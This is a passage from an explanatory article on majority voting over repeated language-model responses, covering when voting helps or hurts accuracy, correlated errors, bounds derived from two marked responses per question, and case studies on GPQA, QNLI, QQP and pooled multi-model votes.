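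But wrong responses also often agree with each other. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied votes of 50 responses from three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, on AIME problems and four-option science questions. They looked only at votes that a wrong answer won. That answer's share of the responses was 3.6 to 7.1 times what each wrong answer would get if the model's errors were spread evenly. On the science questions, that works out at 70% to 87% of the responses. Some of this agreement is built in, because a wrong answer needs a good share of the responses to win at all. When they simulated votes with evenly spread errors and the same success rate on each question, the wrong winners still got 1.8 to 2.7 times the even share. Agreement in the real votes was therefore about two to three times as high as in the simulated ones.

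### Nine votes or seventeen

When a log is incomplete, calculating a separate accuracy range for each number of votes and comparing the two ranges overstates the uncertainty about whether more votes would help. The two ends being compared may require the same wrong responses to be arranged in two different ways.

Gui and colleagues illustrate this with seven responses. Two are correct, and the other five give at most three different wrong answers. The table compares a vote of three responses with a vote of all seven for some of the ways the five wrong responses could split.

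| Wrong responses per answer | Three votes | Seven votes | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.3% | 0% | −14.3 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 27.6% | 0% | −27.6 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 29.5% | 33.3% | +3.8 |

Accuracy can be between 14.3% and 29.5% with three votes and between 0% and 33.3% with seven, depending on how the five wrong responses are divided among different answers. If they are divided the same way in both cases, going from three votes to seven changes accuracy by between −27.6 and +3.8 points. Comparing the two ranges separately would allow a gain of up to 19.0 points, but only if the wrong responses all agreed with three votes and split two, two and one with seven. The largest loss occurs when they split three, one and one, which is neither the most concentrated nor the most even arrangement, so the procedure has to check every possible arrangement.

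When the number of votes increased from nine to 17 on SuperGPQA, this method narrowed the ranges for the four models' average gains by about 78%. For 25% of model–question pairs, it also showed whether the extra votes helped or hurt, up from 2% with separate ranges.

That still wasn't enough to choose a number of votes for the whole test. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the range for the average gain shrank from between −7.7 and +9.8 points to between −1.0 and +2.9. The true gain was 0.25 points. The ranges for the other three models also included zero. The true gains were so small that only the full answer counts could show whether they were positive or negative.

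### Neither accuracy determines the other

In the pool of 20 responses, the same success rate could produce very different vote accuracies. A higher success rate can even go with a slightly lower vote accuracy. If 14 of the 20 responses are correct and the six wrong ones agree, a single response is right 70% of the time and a vote of nine responses is right 96.2% of the time. If eight are correct and the 12 errors are scattered, a single response is right only 40% of the time, but the vote is right 97.8% of the time.

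Even when a model's probability of answering correctly is fixed, the accuracy of a vote depends on how the errors are divided among the wrong answers. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, compares two cases for a question with three options. If the right answer has a probability of 40% and one wrong answer has the other 60%, a vote of three responses is right 35.2% of the time. If the two wrong answers have 30% each, it is right 42.4% of the time. With more votes, the first figure falls towards zero and the second rises towards 100%. Liu proves that the limits differ in this way for any success probability between a third and a half.

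A model can also have similar majority-vote accuracy on two whole tests but very different single-response accuracy. Gui and colleagues also analysed 40 older responses per question from OpenAI's code-davinci-002. Taking the majority vote of nine responses, the model scored 76.6% on Ruin Names, a task about humorous misspellings of names, and 76.0% on Tracking Shuffled Objects, where the model has to follow a series of swaps. Its single-response accuracy was 49.7% on the first task and 71.1% on the second.

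Disagreement among wrong answers only partly explains the difference. Many of the failed responses to Ruin Names were invalid, so they lowered single-response accuracy without adding votes for any wrong answer. Counting all invalid responses to a question as votes for one wrong answer lowers vote accuracy on Ruin Names to 61.4% but hardly changes it on the other task.

The open model Vicuna-13B shows the reverse. Its single-response accuracy was about 15% on both Ruin Names and a task about translation errors, but its vote accuracy was 39.4% on Ruin Names and 28.3% on the translation task. Counting invalid responses as one shared wrong answer lowers these vote accuracies to 6.6% and 12.3%, so the translation task then has the higher score.

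Changing the sampling method can also move the two measures in opposite directions. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, studied power sampling, which favours responses the model was already likely to give. Power sampling raises the probability of each complete response to a power, four in their experiments, and rescales the results to add up to one.

In an invented example, a model has a 30% chance of producing one specific wrong response. It reaches the right answer through two different responses, with probabilities of 26% and 9%, and the remaining 35% is spread over many unlikely responses with different answers. The right answer therefore leads by 35% to 30%. Power sampling nearly eliminates the unlikely responses, which raises the right answer's probability to 36% and the wrong answer's to 64%. A large vote will now almost always be wrong, even though a single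 response is slightly more likely to be right.

Yang and colleagues found this pattern in a set of olympiad-level maths problems. They drew eight responses per problem and weighted the votes as power sampling would. For one representative model, the typical weight on the correct answer rose from 43.3% to 46.4%, but the correct answer went from leading the strongest wrong answer by 13.2 points to trailing it by 7.2. Vote accuracy on these problems fell for all three models in the study, least for Qwen3.5-9B (from 64.7% to 62.9%) and most for Nvidia's Nemotron-4B (from 34.1% to 15.7%).

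## Yes-or-no tasks: what voting cannot reveal

When a question has only two possible answers, the number of correct responses determines the result of the vote. Two models with the same single-response accuracy on a yes-or-no test can still have very different vote accuracies, because each model's probability of answering correctly can vary differently across the questions.

Let $q$ be the success probability on one question. A vote of three is right if all three responses are correct, which has probability $q^3$, or if exactly two are, which has probability $3q^2(1-q)$. The total is

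$$q^3+3q^2(1-q)=3q^2-2q^3.$$

If $q$ is 0.75, this gives 84.4%. If $q$ is 0.375, it gives 31.6%, so the vote is less accurate than a single response. Voting makes the more likely answer to each question even more likely, except when $q$ is 0, 0.5 or 1, where it changes nothing. The table applies the formula to three hypothetical models.

| Success probability | One response | Vote of three | Unlimited votes |
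|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 on every question | 75% | 84.4% | 100% |
| 1 on 75% of questions, 0 on 25% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 1 on 60% of questions, 0.375 on 40% | 75% | 72.7% | 60% |

Someone who knows only that a model is right 75% of the time can't tell whether a majority vote over three responses would raise accuracy by nine points, leave it unchanged or lower it by two.

### Accuracy that rises and then falls

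On a single yes-or-no question, adding votes either always raises the majority vote's accuracy or always lowers it. A test can contain both kinds of question, and accuracy can rise on some at a different rate than it falls on others.

Take the step from three votes to five. The two extra responses can change the result only if the first three split two to one. If the correct answer was behind, it needs both new responses, which happens with probability $3q(1-q)^2\cdot q^2$. If it was ahead, it loses when both are wrong, which has probability $3q^2(1-q)\cdot(1-q)^2$. The difference is $3\{q(1-q)\}^2(2q-1)$. In general, going from $2n+1$ votes to $2n+3$ changes the chance of a correct result by

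$$\binom{2n+1}{n+1}\{q(1-q)\}^{n+1}(2q-1).$$

The sign of $2q-1$ determines the direction of the change. The product $q(1-q)$ is largest at $q=0.5$, so as its exponent grows, questions with $q$ near 0.5 account for a growing share of the remaining change. Questions with $q$ near 0 or 1 settle after a few votes.

Liu uses this to construct several models with the same single-response accuracy, 75%, but quite different vote accuracies. The table gives the results for four of them.

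| Success probability | 3 votes | 5 votes | 25 votes | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on 66.7% of questions, 0.25 on 33.3% | 71.9% | 70.1% | 66.8% | 66.7% |
| 1 on 58.3%, 0.6 on 20.8%, 0.2 on 20.8% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 76.0% | 79.2% |
| 0.9 on 70%, 0.4 on 30% | 78.6% | 78.9% | 74.6% | 70.0% |
| 1 on 49%, 0.51 on 51% | 75.3% | 75.4% | 76.5% | 100% |

The accuracy of the model with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 rises at first, because a few votes are enough to correct its occasional errors on the easier questions. Its losses on the questions at 0.4 build up more slowly. The model in the last row would eventually get every question right, but 25 votes raise its accuracy by only 1.5 of a possible 25 points. Liu constructs a model whose vote accuracy switches between rising and falling infinitely often, although the rises and falls can never total more than 50 points.

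Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, found such a rise and fall in accuracy when they took votes among real responses from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, both on high-school physics questions and on 500 factual claims. The model had to give each claim one of four verdicts. More votes helped on one claim, where the model gave the right verdict 67% of the time, but hurt on another, where it gave the right verdict 34% of the time and one wrong verdict 56% of the time. With four options, the result also depends on how the errors split among the wrong ones, but the same mixture of easy and hard questions can produce the same rise and fall with only two options.

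For a yes-or-no test with just two kinds of question, Chen and colleagues derive the number of votes at which a rising and falling curve peaks. If a share $\alpha$ of the questions has a success probability $p_1$ above 0.5 and the rest have $p_2$ below it, the peak is, up to rounding, at

$$K^*=\frac{2\log\left(\dfrac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\dfrac{2p_1-1}{1-2p_2}\right)}{\log\dfrac{p_2(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_1)}}.$$

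For the model with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, this comes to 4.6. Accuracy actually peaks at five votes and is slightly lower, at 78.5%, with seven.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent example, in which an LLM judge reads the record of a coding agent's work and decides, yes or no, whether the agent met a stated requirement. The paper tested votes of up to nine responses with six models. Five models scored 0.6 to 4.0 points higher with nine responses than with one. The sixth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, scored 0.6 points higher with three responses than with one, but 3.6 points lower with nine. On about a fifth of the requirements, its responses were wrong more often than right.

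The size of that fall should be interpreted with some caution. The score averages accuracy over four categories of requirement, and within each category it gives equal weight to the group of requirements the agent met and the group it didn't. A few requirements in a small group can therefore change the score a lot. The score fell by 2.3 points between seven votes and nine, but the overall share of requirements judged correctly works out to 80.4% with seven votes and 80.2% with nine.

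### Differences that cancel out

Extra votes raise accuracy on a question with success probability $q > 0.5$ by as much as they lower it on a question with probability $1-q$. A question at 0.9 and another at 0.1 therefore have an average vote accuracy of 50%, however many votes there are. The same is true of a question at 1 paired with one at 0, and of two questions at 0.5. Replacing any of these pairs with another doesn't change the test's overall vote accuracy.

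Liu proves that if two models have the same vote accuracy at every number of votes, any difference between their distributions of success probability must be symmetric about 0.5. The complete set of vote accuracies determines how many more questions lie above 0.5 than below it at each distance from 0.5, but not the total number of questions at that distance.

Suppose Models D and E both have a success probability of 0.9 on half of their questions. On the other half, Model D has a success probability of 0.5, while Model E is always right on half of those questions and always wrong on the rest. Both models are right 70% of the time with one response, 73.6% with three votes and 74.6% with five, approaching 75% as the number of votes grows.

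Repeating a question to check the answer is much more reliable with Model D than with Model E. If Model D gives the same answer ten times in a row, that answer is right 99.7% of the time. For Model E, the figure is only 62.9%, because it repeats its errors as consistently as its correct answers. Model E's ten responses all agree on 67% of questions, compared with 18% for Model D, so its users would also be falsely reassured more often.

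Model E is the better choice for someone who uses the same questions repeatedly. That person can test the model's answers against known ones, keep the questions it always gets right and send the rest to a human. With Model D, half of the questions would remain coin tosses after any amount of testing.

Real models make both kinds of error. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied science and trivia questions with free-text answers, and separated errors that a model repeated in all 16 responses from errors that varied. It tested a detector that treats disagreement among responses as a warning sign. When the errors varied, the detector rated a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one 82% to 92% of the time, depending on the model and the test. When the model repeated its errors, the detector did so only 36% to 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

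On the science questions, larger models made far fewer varying errors than smaller ones from the same families, but about as many repeated errors or slightly more. Comparing answers with a second model can expose some of the repeated errors. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. This comparison may work less well for yes-or-no questions, because two models that are both wrong must give the same answer.

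### What two marked responses add

Marking two responses per question against a known answer can separate Models D and E, which no number of votes can do. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) starts from this point.

Let $\mu$ be the single-response accuracy, the average of $q$ over the questions. If the two responses to a question are independent, the chance that both are right is $q^2$. The share of questions with two correct responses therefore estimates the second moment $\nu$, the average of $q^2$. The probabilities of the other two outcomes, one correct response and none, follow from $\mu$ and $\nu$.

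| | Both right | Exactly one right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | $\nu$ | $2(\mu-\nu)$ | $1-2\mu+\nu$ |
| Model D | 53% | 34% | 13% |
| Model E | 65.5% | 9% | 25.5% |

These numbers also split the variation in the marks into two parts. If a correct response scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the variance of a single mark is $\mu(1-\mu)$, and

$$\mu(1-\mu)=\underbrace{(\nu-\mu^2)}_{\text{between questions}}+\underbrace{(\mu-\nu)}_{\text{within questions}}.$$

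The between-question part is the variance of $q$. The within-question part is the average of $q(1-q)$, which measures how much the model's responses to the same question vary. The total is 0.21 for both models. Differences between questions account for 0.04 of it (19%) in Model D and 0.165 (79%) in Model E. This percentage is also the correlation between the marks of two responses to the same question.

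The split also matters for error bars. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses it to separate "prediction noise", which comes from variation in a model's answers to the same question, from "data noise", which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging over more responses per question reduces prediction noise but not data noise. For someone interested only in the questions on the test, only prediction noise matters.

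### How much a vote of three can gain or lose

Averaging $3q^2-2q^3$ over the questions gives a three-vote accuracy of $3\nu-2m$, where $m$ is the average of $q^3$. Two marked responses per question don't determine $m$, but they do limit it. The limits come from two expressions that can't be negative when $q$ is between 0 and 1:

$$(1-q)(q-b)^2\ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad q(q-a)^2\ge 0.$$

Multiplying out the expression with $b$ and averaging over the questions gives

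$$m\le \nu-2b(\mu-\nu)+b^2(1-\mu).$$

This holds for any $b$, and the tightest limit comes from $b=(\mu-\nu)/(1-\mu)$. In the same way, the expression with $a$ gives $m\ge 2a\nu-a^2\mu$, which is tightest at $a=\nu/\mu$. Putting both limits into $3\nu-2m$ gives the range for three-vote accuracy:

$$\nu+\frac{2(\mu-\nu)^2}{1-\mu}\;\le\;3\nu-2m\;\le\;3\nu-\frac{2\nu^2}{\mu}.$$

Three-vote accuracy reaches its lower limit when every question has a success probability of either $b$ or 1, and its upper limit when every question has a success probability of either 0 or $a$. The model with a success probability of 1 on 60% of questions and 0.375 on the other 40% has $\nu = 0.656$ and $b = 0.375$, so its three-vote accuracy of 72.7% is the lower limit. A model with a success probability of 0.875 on six sevenths of the questions and 0 on the rest would produce the same two-response results, but its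 three-vote accuracy would be 82.0%.

With one marked response per question, an evaluator would know only that single-response accuracy is 75%, and three-vote accuracy could be anywhere from 71.9% to 84.4%. Marking a second response per question narrows that range from 12.5 points to 9.4 in this example. It would narrow the range to zero if the success probability were the same on every question, or if it were always 0 or 1.

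The lower limit also gives a simple rule for when a vote of three is certain to help. It exceeds $\mu$ when

$$\frac{2(\mu-\nu)^2}{1-\mu}>\mu-\nu,\quad\text{or}\quad 2(\mu-\nu)>1-\mu.$$

The left side of the second inequality is the share of pairs with exactly one correct response. The right side is the single-response error rate, which equals the share of pairs with two wrong responses plus half the share with exactly one correct. The inequality therefore holds when pairs with exactly one correct response are more than twice as common as pairs with two wrong responses.

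Coin tosses give a ratio of two to one, because half of all pairs have one correct response and a quarter have none. In the worst case, all the errors come from questions with the same success probability, $b$. If the ratio is above two, $b$ is above 0.5, so voting helps on those questions too.

A vote of three raises accuracy by 3.6 points for both Model D and Model E, but only Model D passes this test, with 34% against 13%. Model E fails, with 9% against 25.5%. Failing means only that the two-response results are compatible with a gain, a loss or no change in accuracy from voting.

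The size of the change is also limited. A vote of three changes the chance of success on one question by $q(1-q)(2q-1)$, which is never larger in size than $q(1-q)$. Averaged over the test, the change can't exceed $\mu-\nu$, which is half the share of questions on which the two responses disagree. Voting can therefore improve accuracy very little when a model's responses to the same question almost always agree.

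Liu extends the bounds to any number of votes. The best and worst cases need at most three different values of $q$, which makes them practical to compute. But the range can be very wide. In the example with $\mu=0.75$ and $\nu=0.656$, accuracy with unlimited votes could be anywhere from 56.3% to 93.8%, because small differences around $q=0.5$ decide which answer eventually wins. Marking two responses to more questions would make the estimates of $\mu$ and $\nu$ more precise but wouldn't narrow this range. In general, Liu proves in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* that $J$ responses per question are enough to estimate the accuracy of votes with up to $J$ responses, but can't always determine the accuracy of larger votes.

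### Two tests with real models

Liu tried the method on two standard yes-or-no tasks. In QNLI, the model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and in QQP, it judges whether two questions mean the same thing. Three small open models each gave five responses per example at each of three temperatures, on 8,192 examples per task. The table shows two of the models at the lowest and highest temperatures. The middle columns use only the first two responses, while the gain uses all five.

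| Task, model and temperature | One response | Variation between questions | Gain from five votes, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI, Llama-3.1-8B, 0.2 | 80.7% | 88% | +0.08 |
| QNLI, Llama-3.1-8B, 2.0 | 75.5% | 42% | +2.47 |
| QNLI, Qwen2.5-7B, 0.2 | 84.2% | 98% | −0.03 |
| QNLI, Qwen2.5-7B, 2.0 | 83.9% | 87% | +0.14 |
| QQP, Llama-3.1-8B, 0.2 | 65.3% | 87% | −0.06 |
| QQP, Llama-3.1-8B, 2.0 | 60.2% | 23% | +2.57 |
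| QQP, Qwen2.5-7B, 0.2 | 81.2% | 97% | +0.02 |
| QQP, Qwen2.5-7B, 2.0 | 80.9% | 86% | +0.04 |

At the low temperature, most of the variation is between questions, and voting has almost no effect. Raising the temperature makes Llama's responses to the same question vary more, so voting helps more. But five votes recover only about half of the accuracy lost by raising the temperature, so Llama would do better with a single response at 0.2.

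When Qwen2.5-7B answered each QNLI example twice at temperature 0.2, the two responses disagreed on only 51 of the 8,192 examples and were both wrong on 1,272. From these pairs alone, Liu could rule out a gain of more than 0.46 points from three votes, after allowing for sampling error and for the choice among 18 settings.

Liu also looked for settings where a gain was certain, chose two on development data, and tested each on 6,144 new random draws. One used Llama on longer QQP pairs. The other used Microsoft's Phi-4-mini on QNLI, with random wording of the question for every response. Both ran at temperature 2.0.

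| | QQP, Llama-3.1-8B | QNLI, Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 2,868 | 3,665 |
| Exactly one right | 2,310 | 1,770 |
| Both wrong | 966 | 709 |
| Ratio of exactly one right to both wrong | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Minimum gain from three votes, in points | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Observed gain from three votes, in points | 3.22 | 4.65 |

The minimum gains allow for sampling error, with 95% confidence that both hold. Liu obtained the observed gains by collecting a third response for 1,024 of the draws in each setting. The observed gains are well above the minimums, as expected, because the bound assumes the worst possible distribution.

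A setting can gain a lot from voting and still do worse than a single response in another setting. On the 1,024 QNLI draws, a majority vote of three Phi-4-mini responses was right 81.2% of the time with randomly varied wording, while a single response with the plain wording was right 84.3% of the time.

Voting also reversed a ranking on QNLI. Phi-4-mini at temperature 2.0 trailed Llama at 0.2 by 0.86 points with one response, but led by 0.37 points with three votes and by 1.04 with five. About half of Phi-4-mini's variation was between questions, compared with 88% of Llama's, so it had more random errors for the vote to remove. Qwen2.5-7B, however, was more accurate with one response than either model was with five votes. Voting similarly reversed the ranking of Grok 3 and Grok 3 mini on the AIME.

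When a single forecast is more useful than a range, Liu suggests assuming that question difficulty follows a bell curve and fitting the curve to $\mu$ and $\nu$. Across the 18 settings, the forecasts for three and five votes were off by about 0.2 points on average.

### Repeated responses that are not independent

All these calculations assume that the responses to a question are independent and equally likely to be correct. This assumption fails if a server returns a stored response or if the model's context includes its earlier answers.

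Liu tested the effect of stored responses by running Qwen3-14B on 128 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K. A cache returned each fresh response three times in a row, so the first two responses to every problem were identical. The method therefore detected no variation between responses to the same question and predicted that voting would not change accuracy. The accuracy of larger votes, which included fresh responses, differed from this prediction by up to 0.78 points.

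An evaluator can't detect this problem from the marks alone, because cached responses look the same as responses from a model that always repeats itself. The evaluator has to make sure that every response is newly generated, for example by turning off caching and recording the random seeds.

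## Graduate science questions: a better average and worse results on most questions

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Each question has four options, and the wrong ones were designed to look plausible. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) collected 64 responses to each question from two small models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3-8B. Majority voting raised both models' average accuracy but lowered their accuracy on most questions.

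Comparing one response with a vote of 64 on a single question shows how both can be true. Each question has 64 stored responses, so a vote of 64 uses all of them and has only one possible result. Accuracy on the question starts at the share of responses that were right, then rises to 100% if the right answer wins the vote or falls to zero if it loses. The table shows one question of each kind, with invented counts.

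| | Right responses | Responses for each wrong option | One response | Vote of 64 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing question | 16 | 28, 12, 8 | 25% | 0% | −25 |
| Gaining question | 24 | 20, 12, 8 | 37.5% | 100% | +62.5 |

In a test with two questions like the first and one like the second, voting lowers accuracy on two of the three questions. Average accuracy still rises from 29.2% to 33.3% because the one gain is larger than the two losses combined.

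Bahuguna's data follow the same pattern. If someone with the answer key chose the better of the two methods for every question, Bahuguna puts the resulting accuracy at 46.2% for Qwen and 41.0% for Llama. Qwen's figure is 12.0 points above its single-response accuracy, which is the total the gains add to the average, and 9.3 points above its vote accuracy, which is the total the losses subtract. Dividing these totals among the questions gives the averages in the table.

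| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One response | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Vote of 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions that lose | 112 (56.6%) | 130 (65.7%) |
| Average loss on these, in points | 16.5 | 14.8 |
| Questions where the right answer wins | 73 | 62 |
| Average gain on these, in points | 33 | 44 |

On the few remaining questions, the model never gave the right answer, so its accuracy could not fall. Qwen's largest loss on a single question was 47 points and its largest gain was 66. Llama's largest loss was 46 points and its largest gain was 70.

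### How bad the losses are

The share of losing questions depends heavily on what counts as a loss. Bahuguna counts any fall in accuracy, however small. A question with one right response out of 64 falls from 1.6% to zero, and it counts as much as one that falls from 47% to zero. The number of losing questions is therefore nearly the same as the number of questions on which the vote is wrong (125 for Qwen and 136 for Llama).

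A program that picked one of the four options at random would do even worse by this measure. The right answer would win the vote on about a quarter of the questions. On almost all the others, it would get some votes but lose, so around 75% of questions would count as losses, even though the program's average accuracy would be 25% with or without voting.

The models had little accuracy to lose on the questions where voting made them worse. Qwen was right in 16.5% of its responses to such questions and Llama in 14.8%, both below the 25% that guessing would give. Voting can't lower accuracy on a question if more than half of the responses are right, so it did no harm where a single response was reliable.

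Bahuguna registered the main prediction in advance, which guards against choosing a measure after seeing the results. He used the first 47 questions to form the hypotheses and the other 151 to test them. He predicted that at least 33% of the test questions would lose, and 60.3% did for Qwen and 65.6% for Llama. But the 33% threshold was low enough that random guessing would pass it too.

The gain in average accuracy is less reliable for Qwen than for Llama. On the 151 test questions, Qwen's accuracy was 31.8% both with one response and with the vote, so its whole average gain came from the 47 earlier questions, which were easier. Llama's accuracy on the test questions rose from 25.2% to 30.5% with the vote.

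Voting helped these models only a little on GPQA, whereas it added 18 points for PaLM on grade-school mathematics. It did serious harm only on the minority of questions where the right answer was common but a wrong one was slightly more common. The average, which slightly favours voting, is what matters to someone who asks one question and can't check the answer. The losses matter more to someone who can check answers and would rather see several candidates than one. Even then, a multiple-choice test overstates the value of the extra responses, because 64 random guesses would almost certainly include the right option.

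### What happens with stronger models

Neither of Bahuguna's models was trained in long reasoning, and Llama was barely better than guessing. Bahuguna tried to add three reasoning models but couldn't get usable results from a hosted service on a small budget. The service didn't offer QwQ-32B. MiniMax-M2.7 gave an answer in only 65% of its responses, even with a limit of 16,384 tokens. Qwen3.5-9B used up its limit of 4,096 tokens without giving a single answer. Scoring only the responses that finished would have favoured the questions that need the least reasoning.

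A question can lose a large vote only if at least half of its responses are wrong, so the share of losing questions can't be more than twice the single-response error rate. A model whose single-response accuracy is 75% or higher therefore can't lose on most questions, however its errors are distributed among them.

For the strongest models, voting can reduce accuracy on very few questions. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested eight reasoning models on the US law-school admission test, which has five options per question. GPT-5 got 98.8% of 1,037 questions right with one response each, so a large vote could lose accuracy on only about 2.4% of them. Ku also found that voting over five responses per question had no meaningful effect on performance.

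Fairly strong models fall in between when the test is hard for them. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed GPQA Diamond results that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected, with 50 responses per question. Without a prompt to reason step by step, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had a vote accuracy of 48%, so up to 52% of its results could be losses by Bahuguna's definition. Many of those losses would be tiny because GPT-4.1 tends to repeat the same answer.

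### High agreement and wrong answers

Wang and colleagues found that, on the tests they used, agreement among a model's responses rose with accuracy. Bahuguna sorted the GPQA questions by the share of responses that gave the most common answer, and found a much weaker relationship.

| Share of responses for the winner | Qwen2.5-7B: questions | Winner correct | Llama-3-8B: questions | Winner correct |
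|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 56 | 33.9% | 79 | 30.4% |
| 50% to 75% | 83 | 27.7% | 84 | 33.3% |
| 75% to 100% | 59 | 52.5% | 35 | 28.6% |

When at least three quarters of Qwen's responses agreed, their shared answer was right only slightly more than half the time. For Llama, high agreement did not indicate a correct answer. The questions with the highest agreement had the lowest accuracy, but there were only 35 of them, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 16% to 45%.

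Agreement did help reduce the number of responses needed. Bahuguna tried a rule that draws eight responses, accepts the leading answer if at least six agree, and otherwise takes a vote of 64. It scored 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, each within 0.2 points of always voting, and needed an average of 40 responses for Qwen and 46 for Llama. The rule couldn't identify the questions on which voting would hurt. The probabilities that Qwen assigned to its answers didn't help to choose between its responses to the same question either.

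Ding's results show that a more consistent model isn't necessarily more trustworthy. The Claude rows in the next table come from a smaller check with 48 questions and ten responses each.

| Model | Vote accuracy | Vote accuracy when at least 80% agree |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step-by-step prompt | 58% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 80% |
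| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58% | 64% |

GPT-4.1 reached 80% agreement in 77% of cases, compared with 62% for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini under the same conditions, but GPT-4.1 was no more accurate. Requiring 80% agreement improved GPT-4.1's accuracy by only four points. Opus reached that level on 88% of the questions, so the requirement excluded few of them. Sonnet's agreement was much more informative about accuracy.

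Some of this agreement may come from the order of the options rather than their content. Ding put the options of 48 questions in two new random orders and collected another 50 responses for each order. GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in all the orders on only 56% of questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's on 35%. Both models also chose option D less often than the others, whatever it contained. If the options stay in one order, all the responses to a question share the same bias towards certain positions, and a vote can't remove it. Shuffling the options separately for each response would make some of this bias show up as disagreement between responses.

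Agreement among a model's answers is a better sign of correctness when the model is usually right. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions, most of them from professional exams. They compared each answer with the answers to three altered versions of the question, such as ones with new wording or reordered options. The models were right in 91.3% of 23,170 cases. They were wrong in 5.8% of cases where the agreement score was at least 0.8 out of 1, and in 34% of cases where it was lower.

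The high-agreement group still contained 60% of the errors, because it contained 90% of the cases. In more than three quarters of these errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question. Accepting only answers from this group would reduce the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, but would give no warning of the errors that remained.

### Pooling responses from several models

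Tan and colleagues found that a second model can expose some of the errors that a first one repeats. But models also share errors. In the finance study, both models gave consistent wrong answers in 159 of the 4,264 cases they had in common. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared only about 45 errors of any kind.

Ding found the same tendency on GPQA. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet were both wrong on 14 of 46 questions, and on 10 of those they chose the same wrong option. Given how often each model chose each letter, chance would produce about five such matches.

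Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested whether larger mixed votes could overcome this. They used five open models with between 4 billion and 235 billion parameters, and asked only yes-or-no or true-or-false questions:

- 35 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam
- 100 factual questions from BoolQ
- 100 questions from Com2Sense about whether a scenario makes sense
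- 100 forecasts of events after the models' training data ended

Each model gave 25 responses per question, so a pooled vote had 125. The table shows how voting among a model's own 25 responses changed its accuracy (in per cent) at temperature 1.

| Model | Humanity's Last Exam | BoolQ | Com2Sense | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.3 → 28.7 | 61.1 → 61.0 | no result | 52.6 → 53.8 |
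| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.1 → 11.7 | 74.0 → 79.9 | 62.5 → 38.9 | 50.1 → 49.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11.7 → 8.7 | 80.1 → 80.0 | 65.0 → 41.2 | 49.3 → 45.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.2 → 25.1 | 74.8 → 77.0 | 51.7 → 28.3 | 49.8 → 50.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.4 → 20.2 | 69.9 → 69.9 | 75.6 → 77.1 | 51.8 → 52.1 |

Most of the changes are small, and with 100 questions the vote scores have margins of error of up to about ten points. The three large falls on Com2Sense are hard to believe. For GPT-OSS-120B to fall from 65.0% to 41.2%, the right answer must have received at least 40% of the responses, on average, on the questions where it lost. Votes that close would often go the other way with 25 new responses. But when Denisov-Blanch and colleagues changed the temperature from 0.7 to 1, the winning answer changed in only 1.5% of Com2Sense cases. The two scores may therefore come from different sets of responses, possibly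 because the study also used a second prompt that asked for an answer and a confidence rating.

Pooling responses from all five models didn't reliably improve on single responses either. The study tried five ways of choosing an answer, including a plain majority vote, the most confident response and a vote weighted by confidence. On the forecasts, all five methods were about as accurate as a coin toss.

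The most elaborate of the five rules, called "surprisingly popular", also asks each model to predict how the others will vote, then picks the answer that gets more votes than predicted. Suppose a group is asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 80% say yes, but the group expected 92% to say so. "No" got 20% of the votes instead of the expected 8%, so the rule picks "no", which is correct. The rule works if a well-informed minority knows that most others are wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, the opposite of the rule's choice was right 80% of the time, so there was evidently no such minority among the models.

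That test is unusual, though, because its makers kept questions that leading models had failed. This helps explain why all five models scored far below the 50% expected from guessing. A majority vote will do badly on questions chosen because models get them wrong.

Another experiment used questions with no right answer. The models saw 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and had to choose A, B, C or D after each one. Some pairs of models still agreed more often than chance, with a correlation of up to 0.35. Shared knowledge can't explain this. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute it to tendencies the models have in common.

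The paper also describes yes-or-no questions as the most favourable setting for voting. This is doubtful, because with only two options, all wrong responses give the same answer. The paper credits the success of repeated sampling in mathematics to programs that check answers, but majority voting, which helped PaLM, uses no such program.

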